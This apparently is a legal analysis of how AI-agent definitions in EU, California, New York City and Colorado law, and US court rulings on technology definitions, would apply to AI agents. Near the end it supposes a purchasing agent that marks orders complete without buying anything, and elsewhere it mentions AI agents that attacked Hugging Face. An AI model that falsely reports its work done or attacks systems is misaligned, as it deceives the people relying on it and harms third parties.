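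The European Commission's position that existing definitions suffice is about whether its rules on risk cover agents. Those rules do cover agents built on language models, and a second definition would mainly add disputes about which one applies. That does not make existing definitions sufficient for a law on delegation. A duty to follow the user's directions makes sense only for software that acts for a user, and neither Article 3(1) nor a computation threshold identifies such software.

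A definition of agents also has to keep applying when a company makes small changes to its product's setup. If the travel company made its agent wait for an employee to approve every payment, the agent would no longer work "without routine human supervision", and Delaware's definition would not cover it. The agent would still be an AI system in the EU and an electronic agent under the 1999 act.

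## Laws that look at use: decisions, purposes and markets

Under Delaware's draft, an agent stops being an "AI agent" once an employee has to approve its payments. Human approval can also take software outside laws on automated decisions, which apply when an organisation uses software to help decide something important about a person, such as whether to offer a job or a loan. Coverage under these laws depends mainly on how much the software contributes to the decision, rather than how it works, and legislators have described that contribution in several ways. None of the six test systems makes decisions of this kind, so the recruiting agent, which scores job applicants for an employer, is a better example.

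### How much of the decision the software makes

California's regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027, set the strictest condition for coverage. They apply only to software that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means making a significant decision without human involvement, and that a person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

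New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other sources, including a person's judgment. An employer in any of these situations needs an independent bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

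Colorado has the broadest wording. Its 2024 AI act, which borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system, never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced it in May and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. The term covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The word "assist" alone would cover much of the software in a personnel office, but the act imposes duties only if the output "materially influences" a decision in one of seven fields, such as employment, housing, lending or public benefits. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

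The same recruiting agent can therefore be inside one law and outside another, depending on what the recruiter does with its score.

| Use of the agent's score | California | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rejects everyone below 50 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter confirms each rejection without opening the application | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A trained recruiter decides, counting the score and an interview equally | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
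| A trained recruiter decides, mainly on the application and interview | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the employer's evidence |

New York and Colorado differ most clearly in the third row. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) gives an example of what an employer must tell a rejected candidate when an automated score counts equally with the scores of the employees who interviewed the candidate. In New York, an employer that gave the tool equal weight would not need the audit, because the tool's score does not count for more than any other criterion.

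However, criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence on a decision. Suppose the employer adds the agent's score out of 100 to an interview mark out of 100. The agent's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while the interviewers give most candidates similar marks, with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the total is $20^2+2^2=404$, and the agent's scores account for 400 of that, or 99%. The agent effectively decides who comes top, but under the wording of the city's rules the employer probably needs no audit.

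### When approval is only nominal

California's regulations still cover the agent if a recruiter only clicks "confirm", because the recruiter has analysed nothing. They might not cover it if the recruiter follows a slightly more careful routine. A recruiter who handles 300 applications in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, enough to open the CV, glance at it and accept the agent's ranking. The employer could record this as a review by a trained person with authority to disagree. If the regulator accepts the record, the agent falls outside the regulations even though it still determines nearly every outcome.

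The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would presume that an output had a material influence on a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision matched it. The employer could rebut this presumption with evidence. Crenshaw (2026) objects to the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw argues that it confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software.

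Crenshaw is right that this would happen often. Suppose the agent and a recruiter each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of applicants, and their errors are unrelated. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ of the time. If the recruiter also sees the scores, the presumption applies to all of those decisions, even if the scores changed none of them. But a recruiter who accepts whatever the agent suggests agrees with it 100% of the time, and usually only the employer has the records to tell the two recruiters apart. That seems a good reason to make the employer produce them. The employer could, for instance, have recruiters write down their own view before they see the score.

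Commentators also disagree about how much influence counts as "material". The 2024 act referred to a "substantial factor" and the new one refers to a "non-de minimis factor". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new threshold may be lower. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which covers an earlier draft of the law, reads it as higher, because the old act required only that a system assist a decision and be capable of altering it.

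The Department of Law's notice offered two interpretations of "de minimis". Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, any factor that is not substantial is de minimis, which brings back much of the old test. Crenshaw reports that the department chose the second for its interim draft of 6 October. This also brings Colorado closer to California, because an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer examined other substantial information, understood it and had authority to decide. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, have asked for stronger rules.

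The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. The act takes effect the same day unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before any action begins (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

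The act also gives applicants a right to "meaningful human review" after an adverse decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". A nominal approval before the decision therefore does not excuse the employer from a proper review afterwards.

### A two-line script under Colorado's act

Colorado's definition extends beyond AI. The refund script is not an AI system under the EU's Act, but it is an automated decision-making technology in Colorado because it processes a customer's data and decides that customer's claim. It triggers no duties because refunds are not one of the seven fields. If a landlord used an equally simple script to reject anyone who earns less than three times the rent, the script would affect access to housing, so the landlord would have to give notice before using it and explain its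 role to rejected applicants.

Crenshaw wants the department to confirm that such "if-then" tools are not covered, because they exercise no discretion. The statute offers little support for this, since it excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning, but not scripts that make decisions on their own. The interim draft lets a company rebut the presumption by pointing to a consistently applied cut-off, but this seems to help only when the cut-off is separate from the software's output.

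Colorado's more difficult cases involve several companies. If a staffing agency runs the recruiting agent and an employer relies on the agent's ranking, either could be the deployer, and the department has asked the public which of them should have the duties. The August draft is clearer about the companies that build such products. A company that combines other firms' language models into a hiring application must try to obtain any documentation the act requires of those firms and pass it on to its customers. But a firm whose model ends up in a hiring tool without its actual knowledge is not a developer under the act, so it may have no such documentation to give.

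### What New York's law has produced

Of these three laws, only Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for anyone to study its effects. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required audits and notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

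The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer needs an audit only if its automated tools "substantially assist or replace" its discretion. Employers judge this for themselves and do not have to publish their reasoning, so someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is not covered by the law or is violating it, a result that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

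The audits that employers did publish may be unrepresentative for the same reason. An audit compares how often a tool selects members of different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is $0.30/0.40=0.75$, below the 0.8 often used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers' tools may in fact select groups at such similar rates, but an employer with a worse result also has a reason to conclude that its tool is out of scope.

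A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), suggests that the city's enforcement was missing cases. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential instances. These are only potential instances because the auditors faced some of the same uncertainty about the law's scope as the students. The department also relied largely on complaints, and applicants who receive no notice seldom know that software scored them.

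A legal test that depends on the human's role in a decision is difficult to check from outside. An inspector can establish how much computation went into training a model, but there may be no record of how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep relevant records for at least three years, which should help if the records describe what reviewers actually did.

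### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies a second filter, based on use, to systems that meet its definition of an AI system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, or if its provider intends it for use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. Under the 2026 amendment, the high-risk obligations start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

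An agent's task therefore matters more than its design. In the table by Nannini and colleagues, for example, an accounting agent that processes invoices becomes high-risk if the company also uses it to judge customers' creditworthiness.

Human approval is less effective as a way out of the EU's high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas if they do not materially influence a decision, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The recruiting agent evaluates applicants from their personal data, so it remains high-risk however carefully a recruiter checks its ranking. (EU data protection law has its own test of the human role, which the Court of Justice applied to credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment.)

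The Act's transparency duties also depend on use. According to the European Commission, they apply to an agent intended to interact with people or to generate content. If the manufacturer's negotiating agent deals only with suppliers' software, nobody has to be told that it is an AI system. If its provider also designed it to negotiate with salespeople by e-mail, the provider must ensure that they are told it is an AI system, unless this is obvious.

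Providers have good reason to keep general-purpose agents out of the high-risk class, because its requirements can be hard for an agent to meet. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state the accuracy metrics in its instructions. Accuracy can be measured for a credit-scoring model, whose predictions turn out right or wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast such a model with an agent that allocates limited housing assistance while balancing efficiency, equity and local priorities. No single allocation is unambiguously correct, so it is unclear what an accuracy figure would measure.

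### Whether a disclaimer is enough

The provider of a general office agent could try to avoid these requirements by forbidding customers to use it for recruitment, credit or any other listed purpose. The Act partly supports this approach, since it defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A practical argument for the approach is that no provider can test an agent for every job a customer might give it. The objection is that one sentence in the terms of service would free a provider from the Act's main duties even if many customers ignored the ban.

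Gardhouse and colleagues say the law is unsettled on whether authorities may look beyond the provider's description of an agent to how customers use it. They warn that systems with significant effects could escape the Act's core obligations. According to their summary, the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 take a middle position. The guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

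If the provider advertised that its agent can "run your whole personnel department" but forbade recruitment in the terms of service, the disclaimer would fail. It would probably succeed if the provider described the same software only as a tool for calendars and expenses and repeated the exclusion everywhere. The draft therefore stops a provider from promoting a use while disclaiming it. It seems to do much less when the provider's documents are consistent but its customers ignore them.

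The draft also treats a general-purpose system as high-risk by default, so a provider that says nothing is worse off than one that writes a careful exclusion. This default should not affect the assistant agent, which the travel company sells only for booking trips.

Osmond and Jego object to the whole approach because, they argue, a fixed intended purpose does not suit software whose intermediate steps nobody can foresee. Their objection is weaker when a customer directly requests a listed task such as ranking applicants, which is a high-risk use whatever steps the agent takes. It is stronger when the agent chooses the task itself, as with the manager who asked only for a filled vacancy.

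If the exclusion succeeds, an employer that still uses the office agent to rank applicants becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that its system should not become a high-risk one. The employer must then show that the agent meets the requirements, possibly without any help from the company that built it. For a small employer, that may amount to a ban on using the agent for recruitment, which is perhaps the right result for an agent that nobody has tested for that purpose.

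Colorado's act has a comparable rule for chatbots. It excludes software that gives consumers information or recommendations in plain language, but only if an acceptable use policy prohibits using the software's content in consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends the software for that use. If a landlord asks a chatbot to rank prospective tenants, the landlord intends that use and probably loses the exclusion. The landlord would then have to notify the prospective tenants, but the chatbot's developer would have no duty to supply documentation, because it never offered the product for that purpose.

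### Research and use inside the company

The self-editing agent has no customers, so a provider's duties under the AI Act can apply to its company only if the company has "put it into service". Article 3(11) defines this as supplying a system for first use to a deployer, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Under this definition, a company that relies on the agent every day for AI research has put it into service. Including own use makes sense because a bank could otherwise avoid the Act by building its own credit-scoring system.

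The company would rely on two exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It helps the company that the agent only does research and that the Act does not limit the exemption to universities. But the research may not count as "scientific". Recital 25 deals separately with "product-oriented" research, so the drafters apparently did not regard all commercial development as science. An agent that trains the models its company will sell next year looks much like part of product development.

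Article 2(8) does exempt product-oriented work, but only before a system reaches the market or enters service. The exemption covers the successors that the agent is building until the company sells or uses them. Its effect on the agent itself is less clear, because the agent is both the tool and the thing under development. The company could argue that software that rewrites itself every day never leaves development. The better reading is that development and use can overlap, and that the company put the agent into service when it began to depend on the agent's work. Otherwise, a company could keep any system outside the Act by continuing to develop it indefinitely.

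This has little effect on the agent as a system, because AI research is not a high-risk use, but it could matter more for the model inside it. Under recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If the company trained such a model and runs the agent on it, the Commission could argue that the company must test the model and report serious incidents, even though no outsider has used it. The company would reply that a recital cannot override Article 3(63), which excludes models used only for research before release.

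The words "in the Union" may make the argument irrelevant. A company that runs the agent only in California does not put it into service in the EU, so it would have to look to SB 53's rules on internal use instead.

Colorado's act treats in-house software more simply. A company that builds a decision tool only for itself is not a "developer", so it does not have to supply documentation. But if it uses the tool to choose employees, it is still a deployer and owes applicants the same notices and explanations as any other employer. This suits the act's purpose, since applicants are no better off when the employer wrote the software itself. The act imposes no requirements on the self-editing agent, because that agent makes no decisions about individuals.

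### Laws that do not define AI

Colorado's legislators replaced a definition of AI with one based on decisions, and some laws don't define any technology. MultiState's *What Is AI? State Lawmakers Search for a Legal Definition* describes how New York outlawed intimate "deepfakes" by adding the words "an image created or altered by digitization" to an existing statute on intimate images. The wording covers images made with either an AI model or ordinary editing software, and the victim has the same complaint either way.

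Such laws also last longer. In the handbook by Adams and colleagues, Eleanor Tursman points out that ChatGPT's release in 2022 led to a push to modify capability-based definitions, whereas technology-neutral definitions of automated decision systems needed no update. General laws on discrimination, contract and negligence have the same advantage. If the planner sends a van down a road closed to heavy vehicles, a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care without deciding whether a route search counts as inference. Companies would also gain nothing by choosing an older technique or describing a product as something other than AI.

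California's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face raises questions of this general kind. The state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Courts also ask whether harm was foreseeable and whether precautions were adequate in cases about chemical plants and swimming pools. A court can answer both questions without deciding what the agents inferred or whose objectives they pursued.

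The suit also illustrates the main objection to relying on general law, that it mostly applies after the harm is done. California sued about four months after the attack. The prospect of being sued gives companies a reason to take care, and courts can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity before anyone suffers. But a small company may be unable to pay for the damage its agent could do, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters it too little. Money also cannot remedy the kind of catastrophe that Cohen and his co-authors want to prevent.

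A law doesn't have to define AI to impose duties before software is used. Colorado's law requires notice before an employer uses the software it covers, whatever technique that software is based on. This makes the law's definition very broad, so it needs many exceptions. The legislators listed 14 excluded technologies, from spell-checking to web hosting, and still had to mention machine learning and large language models to specify which spreadsheets are exempt.

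Laws about decisions also prevent only the harm that comes from decisions about people, such as rejecting a job application or a loan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made no such decisions. To require precautions before an attack of that sort, a law has to identify in advance which software needs them, based on the computation used to train it, what it can do or the tools it can use.

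## How American courts read definitions of technology

When a company and a regulator disagree about whether a definition covers an agent, a court decides. No American court appears to have interpreted a statutory definition of AI yet. Companies rarely go to court over a definition that places no duties on them, and neither section 9401(3) nor Colorado's law has done so yet. But American judges have spent decades deciding whether statutes written for older machines cover newer ones, and their rulings are the best available guide to how they would treat AI agents.

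### The phone that counted as a computer

Neil Kramer pleaded guilty to taking a minor across state lines for sex. He had called and texted the victim on a basic Motorola phone, and federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for an offender who uses a "computer". The guidelines take their definition of that word from a law against computer fraud. Engadget's *Eighth Circuit declares RAZR a computer under federal law* quotes the definition, which covers any "electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical, or other high speed data processing device" that performs "logical, arithmetic, or storage functions".

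In *United States v. Kramer*, Wollman (2011), writing for the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, applied the statute's definition of a computer to a phone and upheld Kramer's sentence. Kramer had argued that a phone cannot be a computer if its owner only makes calls and sends texts, and few people in 2011 would have called it one. According to CYB3RCRIM3 (2011), a law blog, the trial judge imposed 168 months and would have imposed 140 if the phone had not counted as a computer.

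The ruling follows a basic rule of American interpretation, that a statute's definition of a word overrides its everyday meaning. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), a case about rifles, the majority called such definitions "virtually conclusive". A company therefore gains little by arguing that nobody would call its software intelligent. A regulator may also need little technical evidence. In Kramer's case, the government relied on the phone's manual and a printout from Motorola's website, and called no expert on what the phone could do, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

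Courts also interpret words in a list by the words around them, so a general phrase at the end normally covers only things like those before it. This rule often narrows a statute, but it would not have helped Kramer, because the listed kinds of device have little in common except that they process data, which a phone also does.

Bloomberg Law's *Basic Cell Phone Qualifies as 'Computer' Under Federal Fraud and Sentencing Laws* (2011) points out that coffee makers and microwave ovens would appear to meet the definition too, although the sentencing guidelines narrow the effect by requiring the offender to use the device for communication. The Eighth Circuit acknowledged, quoting an earlier ruling, that the definition's scope grows as more devices gain "built-in intelligence" and that only Congress may narrow it. A broad definition of AI would likewise cover more devices as manufacturers put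 language models into ordinary appliances.

### Login alerts and the number generator

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls and texts to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system". The definition covers equipment with the capacity to "store or produce" telephone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. A number generator creates telephone numbers at random or in order, so a marketer can call strangers without a list.

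Facebook sent automatic texts to numbers in its database when somebody tried to enter an account from an unfamiliar browser. Noah Duguid, who had never had an account, received several of these alerts and sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The parties disagreed about which verbs in the definition the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" modified. If it modified only "produce", any equipment that stored and dialled numbers would qualify. If it also modified "store", the restrictions did not cover Facebook's system.

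All nine justices sided with Facebook in April 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Facebook Inc. v. Duguid*. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* gives the two main reasons. First, a phrase at the end of a parallel series normally applies to the whole series. Second, Duguid's reading would have made nearly every modern mobile phone an illegal dialling system, and its owner could have owed up to $1,500 for a call. Duguid fairly replied that nobody stores numbers with a number generator, but the Court did not think this outweighed the text and context.

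Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought his colleagues gave the grammatical rule too much weight. He warned against reducing interpretation to "a series of if-then computations". Crews (2021), in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, thinks Alito was right to doubt the rule's force.

The Court accepted that number generators might be "senescent" and left it to Congress to update the law. Shanor expected the ruling to exempt predictive dialling, which uses consumer data to choose whom to call and had already largely replaced random dialling. An AI agent that picks people from a customer database would fall outside this definition for the same reason. The agent might still break the law by speaking to them, because the act separately restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", however the caller chose the number.

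The two courts responded differently when a broad definition led to absurd results. The Eighth Circuit accepted that a microwave oven might be a computer, while the Supreme Court read the 1991 act narrowly, partly because a broad reading threatened phone owners. The difference seems justified, because the grammar in Duguid's case left room for a narrower reading and the broad one would have exposed ordinary people to penalties for ordinary behaviour. Kramer had already committed a serious crime, and the definition only affected his sentence.

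### The rifle with a bump stock

Since 1934, federal law has defined a machine gun as a weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot ... by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock replaces the rear of a semi-automatic rifle, which normally fires once per pull. The recoil slides the rifle back from the shooter's stationary finger, which lets the trigger reset. The shooter's other hand keeps pushing the rifle forward, so the trigger hits the finger again and the next shot fires. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Cargill*, a rifle with a bump stock fires 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with about 60 for an ordinary shooter without the device and 700 to 950 for the military's M16.

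The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) concluded more than ten times that bump stocks were legal. It changed its position in a new rule after a gunman in Las Vegas used them to kill 58 people and wound more than 500 in 2017. Michael Cargill, who had surrendered two bump stocks under protest, challenged the rule.

The Court ruled for Cargill, six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, examined the trigger's parts and reasoned that because the trigger must reset between shots, each shot results from a separate "function". Even if one function did produce several shots, he wrote, the rifle would not fire "automatically", because the shooter must also maintain the right forward pressure. Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the "function of the trigger" was what the shooter does to start the firing. On that reading, pulling the trigger once and pushing the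 rifle steadily forward is no different from pulling an M16's trigger once and holding it back.

ATF also relied on a presumption that Congress does not write laws that people can easily evade. Thomas replied that a law "is not useless merely because it draws a line more narrowly" than its purpose might suggest. The 1934 act still covered ordinary machine guns, which he considered enough to make it effective. Alito agreed, although he had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock. He wrote that Congress could resolve the problem by amending the law.

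The ruling on "automatically" would help a company that used human approval to avoid a definition based on autonomy, such as the one in Delaware's draft. It might be enough for an employee to press "continue" before each action, even without choosing anything. The majority counted the shooter's forward pressure on the rifle as human input, although it also involved little choice. California's regulations on automated decisions make this approach harder to use because they disregard nominal approval.

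### The pistol in pieces

ATF won the next major gun case, *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), in the U.S. Supreme Court. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to hold licences, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. Its definition of a firearm includes "any weapon (including a starter gun)" that will expel a projectile by an explosive, "is designed to" do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. Some companies sold kits of parts instead of guns and said the act did not apply to them. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of the untraceable guns built from these kits in 2017, and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022, ATF issued a rule treating some kits as firearms.

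The Court upheld the rule against a general challenge by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the example of a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a person who had never seen it before turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes. He reasoned that people usually name manufactured objects by their intended function, and so may use the name before the object is finished, as when someone calls an IKEA table a table while it is still in the box. He applied the same reasoning to the frame, the part that holds the firing mechanism, even when a buyer still had to remove some plastic tabs and drill a few holes.

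Thomas dissented, objecting that Congress does not draft laws in conversational language. He argued that a dismantled rifle only needs to be put back together, while the parts in a kit need further work before they fit. He also pointed out that Congress had put "readily be converted" in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames. Alito dissented mainly over the legal test for such challenges and agreed that the act covered the most complete kits.

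Courts normally treat a definition that begins with "means" as complete, and whatever follows "includes" as examples that leave it open. This matters for AI because section 9401(3) uses "means", while section 238(g) uses "includes". An example can also show what the general word covers. One such example is the starter gun, which fires blanks at races. Converting one to fire bullets can take most of an hour, so Gorsuch inferred that "weapon" must extend to some things that are not yet ready to fire. Thomas considered the starter gun an exception that proved nothing about kits.

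The challengers also invoked the rule of lenity, under which doubt about a criminal law favours the accused. The rule had helped a gun maker win a 1992 tax case about a pistol sold with parts for converting it into a short-barrelled rifle. It applied even though the case was civil, because the same words carried criminal penalties. Gorsuch refused to apply it because text, context and structure had already settled the question. An AI company could therefore rely on lenity only as a last resort, if the definition could lead to criminal punishment and serious doubt remained after a court had tried every other method of interpretation.

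ATF got no automatic deference in this case. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided two weeks after *Cargill*, the Supreme Court had ended the 40-year-old practice of federal courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts must now "exercise independent judgment", as *VanDerStok* quotes the ruling, though they may treat an agency's early and consistent view as evidence of what a law means. ATF's decades-long practice of treating some unfinished frames as firearms therefore helped it, while its change of position on bump stocks had hurt it in *Cargill*. A federal agency that thinks a definition of AI covers agents has reason to publish that view early and keep to it. However, *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts reading state law, and most American duties on AI are in state law.

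In the ruling on kits, Gorsuch declined to decide how incomplete a kit must be before it stops being a weapon. He compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until no heap is left. Courts will have to settle the question product by product in later cases.

### One aerial for every viewer

Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee, without the programme owners' permission. When a subscriber chose a programme, the company's equipment assigned that person a separate dime-sized aerial, made a separate copy of the broadcast and streamed it a few seconds later.

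Under the Copyright Act of 1976, only a copyright owner may perform a work publicly, which includes transmitting it to the public "by means of any device or process". Aereo argued that it merely supplied equipment, like a shop that sells aerials and video recorders, and that each transmission was private because only one person could receive it.

The broadcasters won six to three in June 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc*. Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion, reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, relies heavily on history. In 1968 and 1974, the Court had held that cable television companies did not "perform" the programmes they relayed, and Congress rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976 largely to reverse those decisions. Breyer found that Aereo had an "overwhelming likeness" to a cable company, and that its aerials and personal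 copies made no difference that a viewer or broadcaster would notice. Aereo suspended its service within days and filed for bankruptcy that November.

Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent called the majority's test an improvised "looks-like-cable-TV" standard. Scalia thought the subscriber performed the programme, because the subscriber chose it. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card.

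The travel company could similarly argue that the customer makes the booking and the company only supplies the assistant agent as a tool. That is less convincing than it was for Aereo, because an Aereo subscriber picked a particular programme, while the agent's customer gives a destination and a budget and leaves the choice of flight to the software. Breyer's majority left the argument open for other technologies, where a user's part in operating the equipment "may well bear on" who is responsible.

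### Does wording about function last longer?

These cases seem to support the common advice that legislators should define a technology by what it does, because companies can easily design around a definition that describes how it works.

| Case | What the wording depended on | New product | Did the law cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kramer* | Fast data processing | Basic phone | Yes |
| *Duguid* | A number generator | Texts from a database | No |
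| *Cargill* | One function of the trigger | Bump stock | No |
| *VanDerStok* | A weapon's purpose and ease of completion | Gun kit | Yes, if complete enough |
| *Aereo* | Transmission by any device or process | Individual aerials | Yes |

The two gun cases are the best evidence. ATF lost one and won the other, probably because of the wording of the definitions. The justices' attitude to guns cannot easily explain the difference, because four of them, including Chief Justice John Roberts, were in the majority in both cases. Sellers of bump stocks also knew what the 1934 definition required. Sotomayor quotes one that advertised them as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal".

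The pattern is less neat than it looks in the table. The definition of a computer in *Kramer* describes how a device works rather than what it is for, yet it is still in use and now covers too much, because processors have spread into nearly everything. The definition in *Duguid* requires a number generator, so it came to cover fewer systems as number generators fell out of use. Facebook did not have to design its system to avoid that definition, since the system already worked from a list of known numbers. What a definition tied to a mechanism covers therefore depends on what the industry does next. A definition of AI that named language models could come to cover more systems or fewer.

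Functional wording has also failed. "Perform" describes an activity, not a particular machine, but cable companies twice fell outside it before Congress intervened. The definition of a firearm refers to a weapon's purpose, but it also requires "the action of an explosive", so it doesn't cover an air rifle, even one that can kill. Courts have sometimes applied the trigger wording against people who modified their guns. Sotomayor describes a 2003 case in which a man fitted a motorised fishing reel inside a rifle's trigger guard. One pull of a switch made the reel pull the trigger repeatedly, and an appeals court held that the modified rifle was a machine gun.

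The trigger wording does not clearly describe a mechanism. Three justices took the word "function" to refer to what the shooter does, and the wording looks mechanical now partly because the other six read it that way.

The cases better support a narrower conclusion, that a definition is fragile if it makes one replaceable part or step a necessary condition and likely to last if it leaves the method open. But a definition that leaves the method open can cover too much. Thomas noted that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire. That definition would have covered bump stocks, but it might also have banned millions of ordinary rifles, because a skilled shooter can get a similar rate from an unmodified rifle by bouncing it against a finger hooked through a belt loop. Five cases are also a small sample, and they are biased because disputes rarely get this far unless both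 sides have a plausible argument.

### A company that denies its agent has "human-defined objectives"

Suppose Congress imposed safety duties on every system that meets section 9401(3). A company's purchasing agent has learned to mark orders complete without buying anything, and the company says the definition does not cover the agent.

The best argument against coverage would follow *Cargill*. Congress specified where a system's objectives must come from, just as it specified what must cause a machine gun's second shot. Nobody had given the agent the goal it was pursuing, and a court should not ignore the words "human-defined" because the result is inconvenient. Because the definition uses "means", a court cannot extend it to fit a broader idea of AI. Until Congress deletes the phrase, as the OECD did, the regulator's objection is to what Congress wrote, as Duguid's was.

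The regulator's best argument is still the word "can", and the gun cases offer a parallel. An M16 set to fire single shots is still a machine gun, because the definition also covers a weapon "designed to shoot" automatically. The regulator could add that when Congress copied the OECD's text, it left out a sentence about "varying levels of autonomy", which appears in the version Aspen Digital reprints. Without that sentence in section 9401(3), the company also cannot avoid the definition by arguing that its agent is not autonomous enough.

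The cases favour the regulator for almost any agent on the market, since customers buy agents to give them tasks. They favour the company in the rare case of a program that cannot accept a human goal, such as the small data-selecting program that the self-editing agent might build. The statute's purpose would probably not help the regulator there. *Cargill* allows a definition to leave a gap as long as it still covers the ordinary cases, which section 9401(3) would. The *Aereo* majority gave purpose more weight, but it could point to an amendment Congress had passed to cover a very similar business. The history of section 9401(3) contains nothing similar for programs with goals of their own.

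### A company that denies its agent was "designed to act rationally"

Suppose the duties depended only on the fifth limb of section 238(g). The company's best argument is that "designed" refers to what the maker intended. It could say that it trained a language model to continue text and that any pursuit of goals emerged by accident. *VanDerStok* partly supports this, because Gorsuch identified manufactured things by their intended function, and an accidental result of training is not one. If the law carried criminal penalties, the company could also argue that "rationally" is too vague for anyone to know what to avoid.

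The regulator would reply that the company sells an agent, not a bare model. Gorsuch remarked that the name "Buy Build Shoot" made the kit's purpose obvious. A company that advertises software that "finds and books your cheapest trip" has likewise said that the software will choose effective means to an end, which is roughly what acting rationally involves. Thomas, however, objected to letting marketing materials affect whether a piece of metal is a frame, and the majority left open how much weight ATF could give to tools and instructions sold with such a piece.

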